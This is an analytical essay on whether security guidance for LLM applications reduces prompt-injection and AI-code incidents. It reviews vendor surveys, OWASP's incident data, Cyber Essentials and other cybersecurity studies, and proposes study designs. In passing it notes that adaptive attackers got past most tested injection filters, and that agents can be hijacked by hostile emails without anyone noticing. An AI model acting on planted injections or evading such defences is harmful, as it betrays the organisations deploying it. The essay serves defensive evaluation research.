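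Researchers may be able to recover some of this information. A project's history preserves every version of a rules file that developers committed, so researchers who trace a vulnerability to an agent's commit could look up the instructions the agent had at the time. They could do the same for the agent's other commits to see whether flaws were less common when the file contained security rules. The history would not show what the developer typed into the prompt, or whether anyone read the code before accepting it.

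## Whether following the guidance lowers incidents

To find out whether the guidance lowers incidents, researchers would have to compare organisations, products or periods with and without the recommended controls. A brief search of research preprints and the web in early December 2026 found no such controlled study for prompt injection or AI-written code, only surveys by companies that sell security products. A longer search might find one. The lack of studies is no reason to think the controls fail.

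It is also unclear how many developers follow the guidance. OWASP reports that its 2026 list had more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours, but people who download the list may not follow it.

### Surveys of organisations that use AI

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) comes closest to a proper comparison. In December 2025 a research firm telephoned 205 security leaders at organisations with at least 500 employees. They were in the US, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. Among organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed, 76% reported an AI-related incident or suspected one, compared with 17% of those that applied least privilege.

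This gap is too large to be chance. In response to another question, 70% of respondents said their AI systems had more access than a person doing the same job would get. If Teleport used that response to divide the organisations, about 109 of the 144 with excessive access reported an incident, compared with about ten of the 61 without it. Teleport (2026) announced the result as 4.5 times more incidents, but the survey counted organisations with at least one incident, not the number of incidents.

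The incidents did not necessarily involve prompt injection or an attacker. The leaders worried most that an AI system would confidently apply a wrong configuration. Of all respondents, 35% had confirmed an incident and another 24% only suspected one.

Least privilege may well explain part of the gap, since a system with less access can do less damage. But organisations that use AI heavily probably give it more access and also have more incidents. Teleport similarly suggests that financial services had the highest incident rate (84%) because the sector is further along in adopting AI. Hindsight may contribute too, because someone whose AI system has just broken something is likely to decide that it had too much access. Teleport sells access-control products, so it has an interest in the result.

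The same survey found that 72% of organisations confident in their AI deployment reported an incident, compared with 33% of the others. Confidence is unlikely to cause incidents, but confident organisations may use AI more or look harder for problems. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* describes a similar pattern in a 2026 survey by FusionAuth, another vendor, in which the organisations that felt most prepared were hit hardest. These results don't show that preparation makes organisations less safe.

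Organisations can also be wrong about their own controls. In a survey of 202 IT and security leaders covered by SecurityBrief UK, 94% were confident that their AI agents had only the access they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. A study that relied on the leaders' confidence would have classed nearly all of these organisations as protected.

*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) compares periods instead of organisations. It cites IBM's finding that incidents involving an organisation's own AI models rose from 13% to 21% of all breaches, and adds that the share of organisations requiring IT approval for new AI tools fell from 45% to 38%. Weaker governance may have led to more breaches, but two opposite changes over one period are very weak evidence that it did. The share of breaches involving AI models would also rise if more organisations ran their own models, or if other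 kinds of breach became less common.

### OWASP's "defense effect"

OWASP has an indirect argument that defences are working. Practitioners rank prompt injection first, yet it is uncommon in the records that OWASP collected. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the risk would be much more visible without that effort.

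Lambros and Wilson call active defence a plausible cause of the gap between the vote and the data, but they do not test it. Invicti is more definite, writing that low incident counts "mean the defenses are working". Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, interprets the counts the same way.

Like prompt injection, persistent memory poisoning and attacks through MCP ranked much higher in the expert vote than in the incident data, where both came sixteenth of 20. Lambros and Wilson explain the gap differently for these two risks, saying that the threats are new and the public record has not caught up. Either explanation could be right for either kind of risk, and the gap alone does not show which one applies.

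The defences plausibly still reduce incidents. Filters and models trained to resist injection stop many simple attacks in tests, and an agent without a payment tool cannot be tricked into using one. But adaptive attackers got past most of the filters and models that researchers tested. If those defences are working in real use, one reason may be that few capable attackers have tried to break them.

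Evidence that defences reduce incidents would not show that developers achieved the reduction by following the guidance. Model companies train their models to resist injection, which protects every application built on those models, including those whose developers have never read OWASP's list. To separate the effect of developers' controls from that of model training, researchers would have to compare applications that use the same model but different controls.

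### Other explanations for the low count

Perhaps few serious attackers have tried yet. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public websites seemed to be protests, traps or jokes, and Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data. Attackers may be more active in private email, which outsiders cannot see. Researchers could test this by putting pairs of decoy agents online that exist only to attract attacks. The two agents in each pair would be identical, except that only one would have the defence being tested. If attackers rarely try either, there have been few attacks for the defences to stop. If they often hijack the unprotected decoys and rarely the protected ones, that would be direct evidence that the defence works.

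Attacks may also succeed without anyone noticing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of surveyed organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), fewer than half of more than 300 security executives could confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they were authorised to do. An organisation with these gaps might see that a file was sent to a stranger but never learn that an agent sent it because of a hostile email.

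A company can measure its own detection by planting harmless injections that are known to work and counting how many its security team notices. If real attacks are as easy to notice as planted ones, then

*estimated successful attacks* = *attacks noticed* × *planted* ÷ *planted ones noticed*.

A team that notices 20 of 100 planted injections would multiply its count of real ones by five to estimate the true number. Careful attackers may be harder to notice than testers, so the true number could be higher. The evidence that defences work would be more convincing if teams noticed most of the planted injections and still found few real ones.

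Some prompt injections may be recorded as other kinds of incident. For example, the altered Cline package appears as an unauthorised publication. OWASP's classifiers gave each record only one label, but Lambros and Wilson note that many incidents involve both prompt injection and exposure of hidden context, because attackers read the context to write a better injection. The classifiers also put too many records into a few popular categories, including sensitive information disclosure. In a separate check on 46 incidents collected by OWASP's agentic security group, the classifiers reproduced only 26% of the group's labels.

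Reviewers could measure the effect of misfiling by labelling the cause and the consequence of each record separately. If many records of leaked data turned out to start with an injection, misfiling would explain part of the low count. If relabelling changed little, the defences could still be the reason for the low count. The text of most records is public, so anyone could start now, although some records probably do not mention the cause.

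There may also have been too few capable agents to attack. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 73% of organisations expected agents to become vital within the next year, which suggests that agents were not yet vital to many of them. But 43% of organisations in Teleport's survey said AI changed their infrastructure without human review at least once a month. Powerful agents therefore no longer seem rare in large organisations, though Teleport's broad definition of AI also includes chat tools for searching company knowledge.

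Measuring incidents per million agent tasks would help explain the low count. If limited deployment is the reason, the rate should stay about the same as the number of tasks grows. If defences are the reason, agents with the recommended controls should have a lower rate than agents with the same tools but without those controls.

Finally, the count may be low because of the databases OWASP chose. Nearly all of its labelled records are vulnerability reports, which often omit prompt injection. Companies that investigate break-ins for clients could check this by ranking the causes in their own case files. If prompt injection ranks much higher there than in OWASP's data, the low count comes largely from OWASP's choice of databases. If defences are keeping the count low, prompt injection should rank low in both.

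All of these explanations could be partly true. The bias towards vulnerability reports has the strongest support, because it follows from the number of records of each type. There is also fairly good evidence that serious attacks are uncommon on public web pages. Showing that defences have an effect would require a comparable number, such as a count of real attacks that reached an application and failed because of a recommended control.

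### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

Attempts to measure whether basic controls work go back further in ordinary cybersecurity than in LLM security. Cyber Essentials is a UK government certification scheme with five groups of controls: firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user access and malware protection. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, has the same controls but adds independent testing of the organisation's systems, according to DSIT, the UK's technology department. Certificates last a year.

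*Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government speech marking the certification scheme's tenth anniversary, cites insurance data in which certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim than uncertified ones. It also reports that organisations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents through them. The speech presents this as proof that the scheme works.

The difference is impressive, but careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate, and they would probably have had fewer claims anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that certification has no effect at all. Each year 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless ones make a claim. If 80% of certified firms and 20% of uncertified firms are careful, the claim rates are

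certified: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

uncertified: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%

Certified firms would then be 57% less likely to claim, although the certificate did nothing.

A difference in how careful the firms are is less likely to explain the whole 92%. Even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless, the careless firms would have to claim 12.5 times as often as the careful ones. Some of the reduction is therefore probably real, unless the two groups also differ in size, industry or insurance terms.

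The UK government also commissioned an impact evaluation of Cyber Essentials. Its summary, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, concludes that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including large ones that also follow other standards. The full report, *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation*, includes survey results on how confident organisations are in the controls. These results can show whether organisations value the scheme but, like the AI surveys, they are a poor substitute for data on incidents.

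### When attacks lead to more controls

The opposite bias is also common, because organisations often buy protection after an attack. To measure this effect, *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 102 US organisations that had disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 to one of similar size in the same industry that had not. It counted how many of four core types of security product each organisation had before and after the attacks.

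| | 2018 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacked organisations | 1.31 | 1.91 | +0.60 |
| Matched organisations | 1.41 | 1.37 | −0.04 |

The difference between the two changes, about 0.64 product types, is the estimated effect of being attacked. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between the groups and trends that affect both, provided the groups would have changed in the same way without the attacks.

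The 2018 figures are a fairer test of whether the products work than the 2022 figures, in which the attacked organisations had more protection. The gap between the groups in 2018 was small and well within what chance could produce, so the figures do not show that the products prevented attacks. However, the sample is small, and the data record only which products an organisation had, not whether it used them properly.

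Studies of hospitals show that the timing of security investment matters. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, summarises earlier research which found that US hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. Another study separated investments made before a breach from those made afterwards, and found that hospitals that invested early were less likely to have a later breach.

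Gandal and colleagues tried to solve the timing problem with a survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021. The survey was compulsory, and 2,020 of the 2,500 businesses that received it replied. It asked which of 20 security measures they used and whether they had to handle a cyberattack in the previous 12 months. In the raw data, businesses with more measures were more likely to have had to handle an attack.

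The researchers then compared businesses that had fully implemented a June 2017 government directive on cybersecurity with businesses that knew about the directive but had not fully implemented it. Because the directive came out well before the period covered by the question about attacks, they assumed that the businesses that followed it had mostly added their measures before that period.

| | Full implementation | Partial or none |
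|---|---:|---:|
| Businesses | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of measures | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Handled an attack in the past year | 42% | 49% |

A simple estimate of the effect of one extra measure divides the difference in attacks by the difference in measures:

(42% − 49%) ÷ (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ −6.4 percentage points.

This instrumental-variable estimate uses only the variation in security measures associated with the directive, and excludes measures that businesses added for other reasons, such as a recent attack. The simple estimate is imprecise because, with groups of this size, chance alone could move the seven-point gap by about six points in either direction.

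Gandal and colleagues use a model that also adjusts for size, industry and use of online services. For the businesses most at risk, they estimate that adopting all six basic measures, such as two-factor authentication and regular updates, reduces the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. For large businesses that use cloud services, having 18 measures instead of 13 reduces the estimated chance from 81% to 58%.

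This is much better evidence than a raw comparison, but it assumes that following the directive affects incidents only through the measures that the survey counted, which may not hold. Businesses chose whether to follow the directive, and Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a business was "intentionally vigilant". Vigilant businesses may also train their staff better or configure the same products more carefully, in which case the estimate overstates the effect of the 20 measures.

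The survey counted attempted attacks that a security team had to deal with, whether or not they succeeded. Only about a tenth of the businesses that had handled an attack reported any harm. The result therefore supports basic controls in general, but it does not show how much they reduce harm. It also predates the widespread use of AI agents, so we cannot use it to estimate the effect of sandboxes or approval steps.

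### Study designs that could answer the question

A staggered rollout would give the strongest evidence. A company that runs an AI agent for many customers could switch on a new security control for them in random order over several months. At any point, the customers still waiting would be the comparison group. Every customer would get the control eventually, and companies often release new features gradually anyway.

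The main difficulty is that incidents are rare. If *r*₁ is the yearly incident rate without the control and *r*₂ the rate with it, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

customers in each group for a year. If one customer in a thousand has an incident each year and the control halves that rate, *n* is about 47,000. Only a large provider could run such a study. Researchers could make it smaller by counting successful injections that caused no harm, which should be more common, but they would then have to assume that fewer successes mean less harm.

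Both groups would also need the same monitoring, because a filter may record attacks that would otherwise go unnoticed, which could make the protected customers look worse. The comparison would overstate the benefit if attackers moved from protected customers to unprotected ones, so researchers should also check whether the total number of incidents falls.

Secure-coding guidance would be easier to test this way, because flaws in generated code are much more common than recorded injection incidents. A company could give its programming teams a security rules file in random order. Reviewers who did not know which teams had the file would look for vulnerabilities in the code and check whether they were exploitable. This would test the guidance on real projects with the people who normally review the code, though it would not measure break-ins.

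Insurers could compare companies' claims with their audited controls. An auditor would check, for example, whether a company's agents can send money without approval. The auditor would have to record the controls before any claim, because companies may add them afterwards. Cyber Essentials Plus, with its independent tests and yearly certificates, could serve as a model. Claims would still omit small losses and attacks that nobody noticed, and insurers would have to ask on the claim form whether prompt injection was involved.

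*A New Approach to Quantifying* provides a useful example of the data this would take. Gandal, Riordan and Bublil combined information on security measures, vulnerabilities, attempted email attacks and breaches for just under 1,000 small and medium-sized UK firms. Because the data include attempts, researchers can ask whether a firm had few breaches because it stopped attacks or because it received few. However, the data cover each firm at only one point in time, so they do not solve the timing problem.

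Providers of AI agents could also compare incidents before and after they change a default setting. For example, Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code in 2026. Its published figures compare users who chose their own mode, but the change also affected people who had made no choice. Users who had already turned on automated review could serve as a comparison group, because they faced the same new models and attacks but their setting didn't change. Anthropic would have to assess harm in a random sample of all sessions from before and after the change, not only flagged ones.

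Mandatory reporting would make researchers less dependent on news coverage and on companies' willingness to publicise their failures. To help show whether the guidance lowers incidents, each report would have to record the cause separately from the consequence and list the controls in place at the time. Researchers would also need usage figures, such as the number of agents or completed tasks, to turn incident counts into rates. Recorded incidents would probably jump when reporting became mandatory, so the first year would be a poor baseline.

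A reporting rule collects information only from organisations that had an incident. Governments could learn which controls the others had by adding questions about AI agents to a compulsory survey like Israel's. Businesses would say what their agents can do, which controls they had at the start of the year and whether an incident followed. With two or more rounds, researchers could follow the same businesses over time.

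Commercial records of which products companies have installed could supply some of the dates. Hajizada and colleagues used a database that tracks 507 security products, and similar records could show when a company bought an AI filter. They would not show when the company removed an agent's permission to send email, because that involves no purchase. Researchers would need configuration records or an audit to date changes to permissions, which are the most important control according to much of the guidance.
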